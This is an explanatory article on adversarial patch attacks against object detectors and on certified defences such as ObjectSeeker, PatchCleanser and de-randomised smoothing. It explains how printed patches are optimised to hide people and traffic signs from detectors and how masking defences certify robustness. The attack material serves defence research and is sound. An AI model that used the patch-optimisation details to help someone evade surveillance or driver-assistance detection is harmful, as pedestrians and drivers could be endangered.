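# Patch-agnostic inference and patch-specific certification in robust object detection

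## Object detectors, adversarial patches and threat models

An object detector is a program that finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and labels it. Driver-assistance systems use detectors to find pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signs, and surveillance systems use them to raise an alarm when a person walks into view. Security researchers have known since the late 2010s that a printed pattern, called an adversarial patch, can make a detector miss an object that any human would see. A defended detector has to run on images that may contain an unknown patch. Its designers would also like to prove that it withstands attack, which requires different information about the patch than running the detector does.

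### What a detector outputs

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022), which presents a defence against adversarial patches, represents each detected box as six values: four coordinates for its edges, a class label such as "person" or "car", and a confidence between 0 and 1. The user sets a confidence threshold, and the detector outputs only the boxes above it. A lower threshold produces more boxes and, usually, more mistakes.

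To score a detector, researchers compare its boxes with ground-truth boxes, which human annotators drew around the objects in a test set. The usual measure of agreement is intersection over union (IoU), the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose a pedestrian's ground-truth box is 100 pixels wide and 200 high, and the detector outputs a box of the same size 20 pixels too far to the right. The two boxes share 80 × 200 = 16,000 pixels and together cover 24,000, so the IoU is about 0.67. With an error of 40 pixels, it would drop to 12,000 / 28,000, or about 0.43.

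A detected box counts as a true positive (TP) if its class label is right and its IoU with the ground-truth box exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5. Any other detected box is a false positive (FP), and a ground-truth box that no detection matches is a false negative (FN). If the only box near a pedestrian sits 40 pixels off and falls below the threshold, the box is a false positive and the pedestrian is a false negative. Precision is the share of detected boxes that are correct, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of real objects that the detector found, TP / (TP + FN).

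Take a street scene with five pedestrians, in which a detector outputs four boxes, one of them around a lamp post. Lowering the confidence threshold lets the boxes in one at a time:

| Confidence of the new box | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | yes | 1/1 = 1.00 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| 0.90 | yes | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| 0.70 | no (lamp post) | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
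| 0.60 | yes | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/5 = 0.60 |

Average precision (AP) reduces such a table to one number by averaging precision over all levels of recall, which gives the area under the precision-recall curve. Here, each correct box adds 0.2 to recall, at precisions of 1, 1 and 0.75, and the two pedestrians the detector never finds add nothing. The AP is therefore 0.2 × (1 + 1 + 0.75) = 0.55. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean AP over the object classes.

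### Patch hiding attacks

A patch hiding attack aims at false negatives. The attacker controls the pixels in a confined region of the scene, usually by printing a pattern and sticking or carrying it there, and wants the detector to miss an object that is present. (In an appearing attack, the reverse, the patch makes the detector report an object that is not there.)

Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, built an early physical adversarial patch, a piece of cardboard about 40 cm square that a person holds in front of the body. They started from random pixels, pasted the patch onto people in photographs and ran the detector YOLOv2 on the result. They then adjusted the patch's pixels, leaving the detector unchanged, to lower YOLOv2's score for how likely a location is to contain any object. Two further terms in the optimisation favoured printable colours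 and smooth transitions between them. Throughout, they rotated the patch by up to 20 degrees, rescaled it and varied its brightness and contrast so that it would still work after being printed and filmed.

Thys and colleagues' adversarial patch cut YOLOv2's recall on test photographs from 100% to 26.46%. Recall starts at 100% because they took the detector's own output on the clean photographs as the ground truth. A patch of random noise in the same position reduced recall only to 87.14%, so most of the damage comes from the pattern and not from covering part of the body. These figures are for patches pasted in digitally. The only evidence for the printed patch is video footage, in which it worked fairly well as long as the person held it in the right place.

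Newer detectors are still vulnerable to adversarial patches. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put plain grey, white and noise patches on objects in COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, and measured an mAP between 53.75% and 60.10% for YOLOv5. Their optimised patch lowered it to 23.61%. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, Yan, Hu and colleagues (2026) optimised patches against YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 and cut the detectors' mAP to 7.42% and 6.95%, again counting the clean output as 100%. They also had volunteers wear printed patches 24 cm square, and found the attack strongest when the wearer faced the camera from 1 to 1.5 m away, which was the longest distance they measured but is short for a street.

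Attacks that succeed against research models work unevenly on commercial products. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) tested published sign-hiding attacks on four commercial car models. Of 30 combinations of sign, attack, source model and vehicle, 28 had no effect and two worked reliably. One likely reason is that the cars store a sign, once detected, until they have driven past it, so a hiding patch has to work throughout the approach. The results suggest that a drop in mAP on a benchmark overstates a patch's effect on a whole vehicle, although the test covered only traffic signs and the attackers had no access to the cars' models.

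### The patch region set

Before anyone can prove something about these attacks, they have to write down which ones the attacker may use. That statement is the threat model. Xiang and colleagues describe where a patch lies with a grid r of the same width and height as the image, holding 0 at every pixel inside the patch and 1 everywhere else. The patch region set R is the collection of all the grids that the attacker may choose from. Starting from an original image x, the attacker produces

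x' = x ⊙ r + x'' ⊙ (1 − r),

where x'' is any image of the attacker's choosing and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the original wherever r is 1, and the second fills the hole with the attacker's pixels. For a row of four grey pixels x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9) with a patch over the middle two, r = (1, 0, 0, 1). If the attacker paints those two white (1) and black (0), the result is x' = (0.2, 1, 0, 0.9).

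The patch threat model consists of every x' that some r in R and some x'' can produce. R restricts the patch's location but not its content, so the printer-friendly colours of the cardboard patch are a small subset of what the model allows. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring printing and lighting makes their guarantees more conservative than physical attacks require.

The number, shape, size and location of the patches determine R. For example, if the attacker can place one square patch 77 pixels on a side, about 1% of the area of an image 1000 pixels wide and 600 high, the patch fits in 924 × 524 = 484,176 positions, so R has that many members. If the attacker can add a second patch of the same size, they can combine any two positions, which makes more than 100 billion pairs. If rectangles are allowed as well as squares, each new aspect ratio adds another set of positions.

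A larger patch makes the attacker stronger, even though it fits in fewer positions. A square 109 pixels on a side, about 2% of the image, fits in 892 × 492 = 438,864 positions, fewer than a 77-pixel square does. But every 77-pixel square lies inside some 109-pixel square, and the attacker can leave the rest of the larger square unchanged by copying the original pixels into x''. For the same reason, a threat model with square patches also covers round patches that fit inside them. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a square with 1% of the image's pixels, which covers a circle with π/4 as many, or about 0.79% of the image.

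Patch size in R is a share of the image rather than a physical measurement, so a sticker on a stop sign gets larger as the car approaches. *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks*, a survey of 17 defences by Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues, raises this difficulty. Most of those defences offer proofs only for a single small patch, such as one covering 2% of the image. *ObjectSeeker* limits patch size only by excluding patches that cover the whole object, since neither a detector nor a human could then find it.

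For location, *ObjectSeeker* has three models, each relative to the object that the attacker wants to hide:

- **Far-patch:** the smallest distance between patch and object is more than 10% of the image's height along the vertical axis and more than 10% of its width along the horizontal. In the example image that means 60 and 100 pixels.
- **Over-patch:** at least one pixel of the patch falls inside the object's bounding box.
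- **Close-patch:** all remaining positions.

The attacker may place the patch anywhere the threat model allows. A cardboard plate held in front of the chest is an over-patch for the person holding it and may be a far-patch for someone across the road.

Far patches can also suppress detections. *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (Lee and Kolter, 2019) describes a patch that suppressed virtually all of YOLOv3's detections in an image, including those of objects well away from the patch. An attacker can therefore hide an object without touching it. This is possible because a modern network's output at one location depends on a wide area of the image around it. For ResNet-50, a common image-recognition network, the survey by Xiang and colleagues cites an area of 483 × 483 pixels.

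### Adaptive attackers, tests and proofs

A threat model limits what the attacker can do to the image, but not what the attacker knows. An adaptive attacker knows how the defence works and designs the patch to get past it. One older defence, LGS, smooths regions where pixel values change unusually sharply, on the assumption that patches are busier than ordinary scenery. An attacker who knows this can optimise the patch to be smooth as well as effective. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) give this as the reason LGS is comparatively easy to bypass.

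LGS is an empirical defence, so the evidence for it comes from tests against particular attacks. Zheng and colleagues tested nine such defences against a broad set of hiding patches on eleven detectors. Average precision for persons was 30.74% without a defence and 76.53% with NutNet, the best of the nine. Adaptive attacks then removed much of the protection that several of the defences gave. PAD remained effective, apparently because it relies on a large segmentation model through which an attacker cannot easily optimise a patch, but this result covers only the attacks tried so far.

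A certified defence comes with a proof of robustness. In the survey by Xiang and colleagues, the condition to prove is F*(x') = O(x) for all x' in A(x), where F* is the defended model, O(x) is the correct answer for the original image, and A(x) is the set of attacked images that the threat model permits. The condition covers adaptive attackers because A(x) already includes any patch they could devise within the threat model. It may hold for one image and fail for another, so a certified defence distinguishes the images that have a guarantee from those that don't.

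A defence with a proof of robustness can still perform worse against a known attack than one without. When Zheng and colleagues tested defences for YOLOv3 against one patch from a published attack, *ObjectSeeker*, which works by masking parts of the image, reached an average precision of 69.16%, compared with 87.42% for NutNet and 86.57% for PAD. NutNet and PAD offer no guarantee against new attacks, while the guarantee that *ObjectSeeker* can give for some objects covers only the set A(x), which is limited by R.

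In section 2.3 of *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang and colleagues remark that only inference is patch-agnostic. The inference procedure runs on each image in use and keeps the same settings whatever the patch's shape, size and location. Certification, which checks a guarantee against every attack in a threat model, is patch-specific because it needs a stated region set R and its result holds only for that set.

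## When a defence counts as patch-agnostic

In *PatchDEMUX*, Jacob, Xiang and Mittal (2025) define a certifiable defence against patches as a pair of procedures:

- **Inference**, INFER_σ(x), takes an image x and returns a prediction.
- **Certification**, CERT_σ(x, y, R), takes a clean image x, its correct label y and the patch region set R. It returns a lower bound on how good the prediction stays under any attack that R allows.

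The symbol σ stands for the security parameters, which are settings the defender chooses in advance, such as the number of masks.

Inference is patch-agnostic if σ stays the same while R varies. The absence of R from the inputs to inference is not enough, because no defence is told at run time what patch the attacker is using. The defender may still have used R to choose σ, in which case the settings contain information about the patch.

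On its own this condition is too easy to meet, because a detector with no defence at all also runs with the same settings against every patch. In *ObjectSeeker*, Xiang and colleagues add that the one setting should achieve "non-trivial" robustness against different region sets. They attach no figure to that, so there is some room for judgement. In practice one can ask whether the defender has to change a setting before certification can succeed again when the attacker switches to a larger or longer patch. (Some uncertified defences, such as PAD, also go by the name patch-agnostic. There the word describes only the settings, as there is no certificate to keep.)

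Most certified defences protect image classifiers, which give one label to a whole image instead of drawing boxes around objects. These defences vary considerably in how they fare on the patch-agnostic test.

### Masks built for one patch size

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) protects a classifier by hiding parts of the image. If a mask hides the whole patch, the attacker has no influence on what the classifier sees. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so *PatchCleanser* tries a set of masks in different places. The set must be R-covering, meaning that for every patch region in R, at least one mask hides all of it. Each mask q, like each region r in R, is a grid with 0 at the pixels it covers and 1 elsewhere. The set is R-covering if, for every r in R, it contains some q with q[i, j] ≤ r[i, j] at every pixel (i, j).

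One of the masked copies is then free of the patch, but the defender can't tell which one. *PatchCleanser* finds out by masking twice:

1. Apply each mask in turn and classify each masked copy. If all the labels agree, output that label.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose label disagrees with the majority. Keep it in place, add every mask in the set in turn as a second mask, and classify again. If all these two-mask copies get the same label, output it.
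3. If no disagreeing mask passes this check, output the majority label.

Suppose the image shows a dog and the patch makes the classifier label it "cat". Most one-mask copies still contain the patch and are labelled "cat", one is labelled "fox", and the copy whose mask hides the patch is labelled "dog". The defence then adds each of the second masks in turn to the "fox" copy. One of them hides the patch and changes the label to "dog", so the labels disagree and the defence rejects "fox". In the "dog" copy, the patch is already hidden. The labels all agree when the second masks are added, so the defence outputs "dog".

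The paper proves that the defence always outputs the correct label if the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every possible pair of masks, a condition it calls two-mask correctness. Step 1 can't output a wrong label, because the copy without the patch always gets the right label, so the copies can't all agree on a wrong one. Step 2 can't either, because one of the second masks always hides the patch. If the majority label is wrong, the correct label is among the disagreeing ones, and step 2 outputs it before step 3 can output the majority label.

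Each part of the argument relies on some mask hiding the patch, so the certification procedure first checks that the mask set is R-covering. If it isn't, certification fails for every image, however well the classifier handles masks.

To build the set, the defender slides a mask across the image in equal steps. Let p be the width of the patch, s the stride from one mask to the next and m the width of the mask. A patch that just fails to fit inside the first mask starts at pixel m − p + 1, counting from 0. The second mask starts at pixel s, and it catches that patch only if m − p + 1 is at least s. The smallest mask that leaves no gap therefore has width

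m = p + s − 1.

The stride s depends on how many masks the defender can evaluate. For k masks along an axis of n pixels, s is (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up. *PatchCleanser* uses six masks per axis by default, or 36 in all.

For an image 224 pixels wide and a square patch 32 pixels wide (about 2% of the image), the stride is 193 / 6, rounded up to 33, and the mask width is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. The masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last one shifted back to end at the image's edge. A patch on pixels 32 to 63 just fits inside the first mask, which ends at pixel 63. If the patch moves one pixel to the right, it fits inside the second mask.

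A 33-pixel patch on pixels 32 to 64 fits inside no mask, because the first mask ends one pixel before the patch does and the second starts one pixel after the patch does. Patches starting at pixels 65, 98 and 131 have the same problem, so the masks miss four of the 192 possible starting points along each axis. For a square patch, that is 1,520 of 36,864 positions, or about 4%. Since the attacker chooses the position, these gaps void the certificate for every image, even though the one-pixel-wide strip left visible may do little harm in practice.

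The settings of *PatchCleanser* depend on the patch's size and shape, but not on its location or content. For example, a strip 5 pixels high and 100 wide has 500 pixels, about half as many as the 32-pixel square, but no 64-pixel mask can cover it completely.

### The price of a cautious estimate

A defender who doesn't know the patch size can assume a larger patch than the attacker is likely to use. This is safe in *PatchCleanser*, because a mask that hides a large square also hides any smaller one inside it. But it requires larger masks, which leave less of the image visible to the classifier.

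Xiang and colleagues evaluated *PatchCleanser* for patches of different sizes on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured certified robust accuracy, the share of test images for which certification succeeds. Once the masks cover the patch, certification depends only on whether the classifier is right under every pair of masks, so the result for a 64-pixel patch also applies to a 32-pixel patch that the defender assumes is 64 pixels. The table shows how much overestimating a 32-pixel patch lowers certified robust accuracy, with mask sizes calculated from the rule above.

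| Patch width assumed | Mask width | Share of the image under one mask | Certified robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 64 pixels | 8% | 62.1% |
| 64 pixels | 90 pixels | 16% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 130 pixels | 34% | 20.5% |

Accuracy on clean images falls much less. It is 83.9% when the assumed patch is 32 pixels wide and still above 80% at 112 pixels, and it collapses only at 192 pixels, when the masks hide most of the picture. A defender who classifies photographs of single objects can therefore overestimate the patch size without losing much clean accuracy, although fewer images will be certified.

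Assuming a larger patch reduces accuracy more when an image contains several objects. *PatchDEMUX* extends *PatchCleanser* to multi-label classification, in which the system lists every class present in the image. It treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question and runs the double-masking procedure on each. Jacob and colleagues varied the assumed patch size on COCO while keeping the number of masks fixed. Average precision on clean images fell from 85.7% at the smallest estimate to 70.0% at the largest, where the assumed patch covers 32% of the image. Certified average precision was close to zero at the largest estimate.

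The double-masking steps suggest why accuracy drops on clean images. Suppose one mask is large enough to hide the only bicycle in the scene. The model finds no bicycle in that copy, which disagrees with the majority. Adding a second mask to that copy doesn't bring the bicycle back, so all the resulting two-mask copies agree and the output is "no bicycle", although nobody has attacked the image. Larger masks can hide more small objects in this way. Jacob and colleagues point out that a person would easily spot a patch covering 32% of an image, so the largest estimate is an extreme case.

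A defender can also allow for uncertainty about the patch's shape. Xiang and colleagues replace the single assumed square with six rectangles, chosen so that any rectangular patch with at most 1% of the pixels of a 224 × 224 image, or about 502 pixels, fits inside at least one of them. Their sizes, as height × width, are 5 × 224, 12 × 83, 23 × 38, 39 × 20, 84 × 12 and 224 × 5. Any patch up to 5 pixels high fits inside the first. A patch 6 to 12 pixels high can be at most 83 pixels wide without exceeding the area limit, so it fits inside the second, and the same reasoning covers the other heights. The defender then builds masks for all six rectangles.

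On 500 ImageNet images, this lowered certified robust accuracy from 68.2%, for masks that cover only a 1% square, to 49.8%, but did not lower clean accuracy. This is an intermediate case because one setting works for thousands of shapes, but the defender still has to specify the largest patch area. A patch covering 1.5% of the image could again be too large for any mask to cover.

Newer masking defences still depend on patch size. *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) needs only one round of masking and raises certified robust accuracy to 75.5% for a 2% patch on ImageNet. It places the masks so that each possible patch fits inside k of them, with k = 6 in the main experiments. If the labels of the masked copies disagree and one label occurs exactly k times, *CertMask* outputs that label. Otherwise, it outputs the majority label.

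The mask spacing and the count are both based on a known patch size. A patch smaller than the assumed size fits inside more than k masks at many positions, so the correct label may occur too often to satisfy the rule. Overestimating the patch size is therefore less clearly safe than in *PatchCleanser*. Lyu and colleagues list unknown patch sizes as future work.

Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems*, present HiCert, which warns about a suspect image instead of recovering its label. For each image in deployment, HiCert classifies a set of masked copies. It warns if any copy gets a different label from the unmasked image, or if the classifier's confidence on any copy is below a threshold τ. A labelled test image is certified if the classifier's confidence is below τ on every masked copy it mislabels.

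This works because a mask that hides the patch produces the same copy from the attacked image as from the clean one. If the copy gets the correct label, that label differs from the attacker's and triggers a warning. If the copy gets a wrong label, its confidence is low, which also triggers a warning. With τ = 0.8 and a 2% patch on ImageNet, 82.0% of the images are both correctly classified and certified, close to the classifier's plain accuracy of 82.5%. However, the defence raises a false alarm on 48.6% of the clean images that the classifier gets right.

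HiCert needs a mask that hides the whole patch, so Zhou and colleagues build the mask set from the patch region set. The warning procedure, which runs in deployment, therefore depends on the assumed patch size and shape. A defender who expects a larger patch must replace the deployed masks as well as repeat the certification.

### A vote that works for any patch size

Levine and Feizi (2020), in *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, took a different route before any of these papers appeared. Their classifier never sees the whole image. It sees one vertical band of pixels, b pixels wide, with everything else blanked out, and votes for a class or abstains. This is repeated for every position of the band, wrapping around at the image's edge, and the class with the most votes wins. (The method also works with horizontal bands or square blocks, but vertical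 bands certified the most images.)

A patch p pixels wide touches p + b − 1 of the bands, wherever it lies. The attacker can change the votes of those bands and no others. In the worst case each of them moves from the leading class to its closest rival, which lowers one count and raises the other, so the lead shrinks by two votes per band. The prediction is certain to survive if the leading class is ahead of every other class by at least

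2(p + b − 1) votes,

plus one where the rule for breaking ties would favour the rival.

A CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide and gets 32 votes when the bands are 4 pixels wide. If 26 votes go to "dog", 5 go to "cat" and one band abstains, "dog" leads by 21. A patch 5 pixels wide touches 8 bands, so certification requires a lead of 16, and the image is certified. A 7-pixel patch requires a lead of 20, or 21 with the tie-break, so the image is still certified. An 8-pixel patch requires a lead of 22, so certification fails.

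The voting procedure is the same in all three cases. The patch width p appears only in the margin, which is part of certification, while inference uses the band width and an abstention threshold. This method, called de-randomised smoothing, therefore already separates patch-agnostic inference from patch-specific certification, although Levine and Feizi don't describe it in those terms.

The same vote also covers some shapes that the original theorem for square patches leaves out. With vertical bands, only the patch's width matters, so a full-height strip 5 pixels wide touches no more bands than a 5 × 5 square does. But a strip across the full width touches every band, so no lead in the vote is large enough for certification.

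Measurements also show the difference from *PatchCleanser*. When Xiang and colleagues ran both defences on ImageNet against patches covering 1%, 2% and 3% of the image, the clean accuracy of de-randomised smoothing stayed at 44.4%, which they attribute to its fixed parameters. Its certified robust accuracy fell from 17.7% to 14.0% and then 11.2%. The clean accuracy of *PatchCleanser* fell slightly, from 84.1% to 83.8%, because it used a new set of masks for each patch size.

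*Filtered-ViT* (2025), a later defence against multiple patches, argues that the guarantees of de-randomised smoothing rest on assumptions about patch size and placement that don't always hold in practice. This is correct, but it affects only the certificate. A user who assumed the wrong patch size has to recalculate the margin but doesn't have to change the vote.

Levine and Feizi may, however, have chosen the band width to suit a particular patch size, which would make σ depend partly on R. They report results for the parameters that gave the highest certified accuracy, with one patch size per dataset (5 × 5 pixels on CIFAR-10, for instance). A band width that suits small patches may certify fewer images against larger ones, but the proof still holds, whereas *PatchCleanser* certifies nothing if its masks are one pixel too narrow.

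### What was new in *ObjectSeeker*

Xiang and colleagues describe *ObjectSeeker* as the "first patch-agnostic masking strategy that achieves certifiable robustness". They compare it with four earlier certified defences that hide the patch (Minority Reports, PatchGuard, PatchGuard++ and *PatchCleanser*), all of which need information about the patch for inference. The comparison does not include de-randomised smoothing. The claim is reasonable because it is limited to masking, but it would be wrong to conclude that *ObjectSeeker* was the first certified defence of any kind with patch-agnostic inference.

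The importance of the narrower claim depends on the benefits of masking. De-randomised smoothing does not need the patch size because it shows the classifier such narrow bands of the image that most of them miss any small patch. Showing so little of the image also limits its clean accuracy on ImageNet to 44%, compared with about 84% for *PatchCleanser*. A masking defence is meant to hide the patch while keeping as much of the scene as possible, so it seems to need the patch size to set how much to hide. *ObjectSeeker* avoids this need by masking everything on one side of each line in a fixed set across the image, so the number of lines is the only setting needed to build the masks.

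The approach also suits object detection better. A detector has to find where an object begins and ends, and a band a few pixels wide would seldom show enough of a car to draw a box around it. Because *ObjectSeeker* keeps larger parts of the image visible, it can use an ordinary detector without retraining it.

The parameters of Xiang and colleagues' defence also depend less on the patch than those of Levine and Feizi's. Xiang and colleagues chose the number of lines and the threshold for discarding duplicate boxes so that performance on clean validation images dropped by only about 1%, a criterion that does not involve patch size. They kept the same settings for every patch they certified against.

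### Assumptions that remain

*ObjectSeeker* is agnostic to the patch's size, shape and location, within limits. It excludes patches that cover the whole object, which is an assumption about size. Xiang and colleagues argue that this assumption gives their defence no special advantage. That seems right under the definition above, because no parameter depends on the assumption. If a patch does cover the whole object, inference runs as before, but the object has no certificate.

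*ObjectSeeker* is not agnostic about the number of patches. It assumes a single patch, and two patches on opposite sides of the image can defeat every mask in its standard set, because a mask that hides one leaves the other in view. To handle two patches, Xiang and colleagues build a new set from all combinations of two masks, which means the defender has to change a setting when R changes.

De-randomised smoothing does better in this one respect, because the vote stays the same. Two patches of width p touch at most 2(p + b − 1) bands, so doubling the required lead is enough to certify against both. But the required lead soon becomes hard to reach. In the CIFAR-10 example, two 5-pixel patches require a lead of 32 votes, which "dog" could get only if all 32 bands voted for it and none for any other class.

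## How ObjectSeeker detects objects without knowing the patch

*ObjectSeeker* runs an ordinary detector many times on the same image, each time with a different part blacked out, and then combines the boxes. Xiang and colleagues set this out as Algorithm 1, which has seven steps:

1. Draw k vertical and k horizontal lines across the image at even spacing.
2. For each line, make two copies of the image, each with everything on one side of the line masked. This gives 4k masked images.
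3. Run the detector on every masked image and keep the boxes whose confidence exceeds a threshold γ_m. These are the masked boxes.
4. Run the detector on the full image and keep the boxes whose confidence exceeds a second threshold, γ_b. These are the base boxes.
5. Discard every masked box that mostly lies inside a base box with the same class label.
6. Group the remaining masked boxes into clusters and replace each cluster with the union of its boxes.
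7. Output the base boxes together with these unions.

### Masks that end at a line

Xiang and colleagues call the two sides of a line "image halves", although they are equal only when the line runs through the middle. The lines lie at multiples of the image's width (or height) divided by k + 1, rounded up. For a 500 × 500 pixel image and k = 4, the lines lie at 100, 200, 300 and 400 on each axis, and these eight lines produce 16 masked images.

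Suppose a patch covers pixels 220 to 260 from the left edge (x) and 150 to 190 from the top (y). None of the lines crosses it, so it lies entirely on one side of each. Each line therefore gives one mask that removes the patch and one that leaves it in view, so 8 of the 16 masks remove it.

The defender doesn't know which eight masked images are free of the patch, and some of those eight also hide the object. In this example, a car occupies x 280–440 and y 140–220, just to the right of the patch. The table lists the eight images.

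| Line | Side left visible | Share of the car visible |
|---|---|---|
| x = 100 | left | 0% |
| x = 200 | left | 0% |
| x = 300 | right | 87.5% |
| x = 400 | right | 25% |
| y = 100 | above | 0% |
| y = 200 | below | 25% |
| y = 300 | below | 0% |
| y = 400 | below | 0% |

The detector needs to recognise each object in only one masked image, which can differ from object to object. It will probably recognise the car in the third image, where only the car's first 20 pixels are missing. A pedestrian near the left edge would be hidden in that image but may be visible in the one that shows everything left of x = 200.

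If the patch moves 40 pixels to the left, it straddles the line at x = 200. Neither mask from that line removes it, but each of the other seven lines still provides one mask that does. In general, a patch that crosses c lines leaves 2k − c masks that remove it. A strip 20 pixels high across the full width of the image crosses all four vertical lines. If it fits between two horizontal lines, four masks remove it. Unlike the fixed-size masks in *PatchCleanser*, these masks extend to the edge of the image, so as a patch grows, it rules out a few lines at a time.

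To defeat every mask, a rectangular patch must cross the outermost lines on both axes. In the example, it would need to be more than 300 pixels wide and more than 300 pixels high, covering over 36% of the image. With k = 30, it would need to span about 94% of the image's width and height. For a patch of another shape, the same condition applies to the rectangle that encloses it. A thin diagonal strip from corner to corner has few pixels but crosses every line, so the claim that the masks handle a patch of any shape has exceptions.

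More lines leave more of the object visible. With k = 30, the lines in the example are 17 pixels apart, and one, at x = 272, falls in the gap between the patch and the car. Masking everything to its left removes the patch and leaves the whole car in view. Extra lines help less when the patch is on the car. If the attacker moves the patch to x = 340–380, the detector has to recognise the car from a fragment, because no patch-free image shows more than 25% of the car at k = 4, or 37.5% at k = 30.

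### Why the boxes need pruning

The simplest defence would output every box from every masked image. An attacker can't suppress a box that the detector finds once a mask covers the patch, so recall would stay high. But precision would be very low even without an attack. In Xiang and colleagues' example, the detector finds a motorbike once in the full image and eight more times in masked images. At most one of these nine boxes can count as a true positive, so precision for this object is at most 1/9. When they tested *ObjectSeeker* with pruning switched off, precision was very low.

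Detectors normally remove duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the most confident box and deletes any other box whose IoU with it exceeds a threshold. This works for near-identical boxes, but it can miss the duplicates that half-image masks produce, which are boxes around parts of objects. A box around the visible quarter of the car has an IoU of 0.25 with a box around the whole car, and boxes around the car's left and right halves don't overlap.

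The pruning also has to work when some of the boxes come from the attacker. In the example, eight masked images and the full image still contain the patch, so the attacker may be able to make the detector report boxes there that match no real object. A majority vote would be unsafe because only three of the 16 masked images show any of the car without the patch, and the other 13 would outvote them. Averaging the coordinates of similar boxes would also be unsafe because the attacker's boxes could move the average away from the car.

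### Filtering and merging

*ObjectSeeker* compares boxes by intersection over area (IoA), the share of the first box that the second one covers:

IoA(b₀, b₁) = area of (b₀ ∩ b₁) / area of b₀.

If the two boxes have different class labels, the IoA is zero. The filtering step discards a masked box b_m if IoA(b_m, b_b) > τ for some base box b_b, with τ = 0.6 by default.

On a clean image, the detector produces a base box around the whole car. A masked box around the car's rightmost quarter lies entirely inside that base box, so its IoA is 1 and the filter removes it, even though the IoU is only 0.25. If the order of the two boxes were reversed, the IoA would be 0.25, because the masked box covers only a quarter of the base box, and the filter would keep the duplicate.

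To make the filter delete a good masked box, an attacker has to plant a base box with the same label that covers more than 60% of it. *ObjectSeeker* outputs every base box, so the planted box marks the object that the attacker wanted to hide. If the planted box covers less, the filter keeps the good box. From this, Xiang and colleagues prove that if a masked box is good enough, the output always includes a detection of the object.

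When a patch hides the car in the full image, there is no base box around it and its masked boxes pass the filter. To merge them, *ObjectSeeker* uses DBSCAN, a standard clustering algorithm that links items closer together than a distance ε and lets clusters grow link by link. The distance between two boxes is

1 − max(IoA(b₀, b₁), IoA(b₁, b₀)),

and ε is 0.1, so two boxes are linked if more than 90% of either lies inside the other.

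If the detector finds the car in the images to the right of x = 300 and x = 400, the smaller box lies inside the larger one, so their distance is 0 and their union is a box from x = 300 to x = 440. Its IoU with the true box is 0.875, above the usual threshold of 0.5. If the detector also recognises the 20-pixel strip of the car below y = 200, 87.5% of that strip lies inside the larger box. The distance is therefore 0.125, slightly too large for a link, so the strip appears in the output as a second, false box. Boxes can also be linked indirectly. Boxes around the left and right halves of a car share no pixels, but they join the same cluster if a third box contains both.

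DBSCAN often treats isolated items as noise and drops them. Here, that could cause a missed object, since an object may be detected in only one masked image. Xiang and colleagues set the algorithm to make an isolated box its own cluster. Taking the union of the boxes in a cluster is also cautious, because boxes added by the attacker can't shrink the covered part of an object.

However, the attacker can make the union larger. A planted "car" box that fills most of the image could absorb every box around a real car, and the output would then give little information about where the car is. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that a defence built on IoA may output boxes as large as the image. This matters less for a system that only has to detect whether a pedestrian is present than for one that has to steer around them.

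ObjectSeeker also has a variant that gives tighter boxes. It separates the masked boxes that lie more than 5% of the image's width and height away from the mask. These probably show complete objects, so the variant filters them by IoU with a threshold of 0.8 and merges them by non-maximum suppression. It handles the remaining boxes with IoA as before. With the detector YOLOR on PASCAL VOC, a photograph dataset with 20 object classes, the variant reaches an average precision of 92.8% on clean images, compared with 92.9% for the standard version. Its stronger guarantee applies only to far patches.

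### What the settings trade off

| Setting | Default | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Number of lines, k | 30 per axis | Masks fit more closely around the patch, but more duplicates survive pruning and the detector runs more often |
| Filtering threshold, τ | 0.6 | The guarantee is stronger, but the filter misses more duplicates |
| Confidence threshold for masked boxes, γ_m | depends on γ_b | Fewer false boxes, but also fewer chances to recover a hidden object |
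| Confidence threshold for base boxes, γ_b | set by the user | Higher precision and lower recall, as in any detector |

The two confidence thresholds are linked by a formula:

γ_m = max(α, γ_b + (1 − γ_b) · β).

For YOLOR on VOC, α and β are both 0.8. If the user sets γ_b to 0.5, then γ_m is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9, and it never drops below 0.8. A masked box therefore needs higher confidence than a base box to count, which makes sense because the detector has 120 extra opportunities per image to report something false. Different detectors produce different ranges of confidence values, so α and β have to be adjusted for each detector and dataset, but these adjustments don't involve the patch. For YOLOR on COCO, α is 0.7 and β is 0.5.

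Xiang and colleagues chose these settings on clean validation images. The performance curves for two random halves of the test data looked almost identical, so the settings are probably not tailored to particular photographs.

The choice of k was not completely independent of the patch, though. Clean performance falls by less than half a percentage point as k grows, so it gives little reason to choose any particular value. ObjectSeeker uses 30 because more lines hardly increased certified recall, the share of labelled objects for which certification succeeds, against a patch covering 1% of the image. This could have favoured small patches, but comparing several values of k against over-patches covering 1% to 100% of the image gave very similar curves. The defence still qualifies as patch-agnostic, since k stays at 30 whatever the patch.

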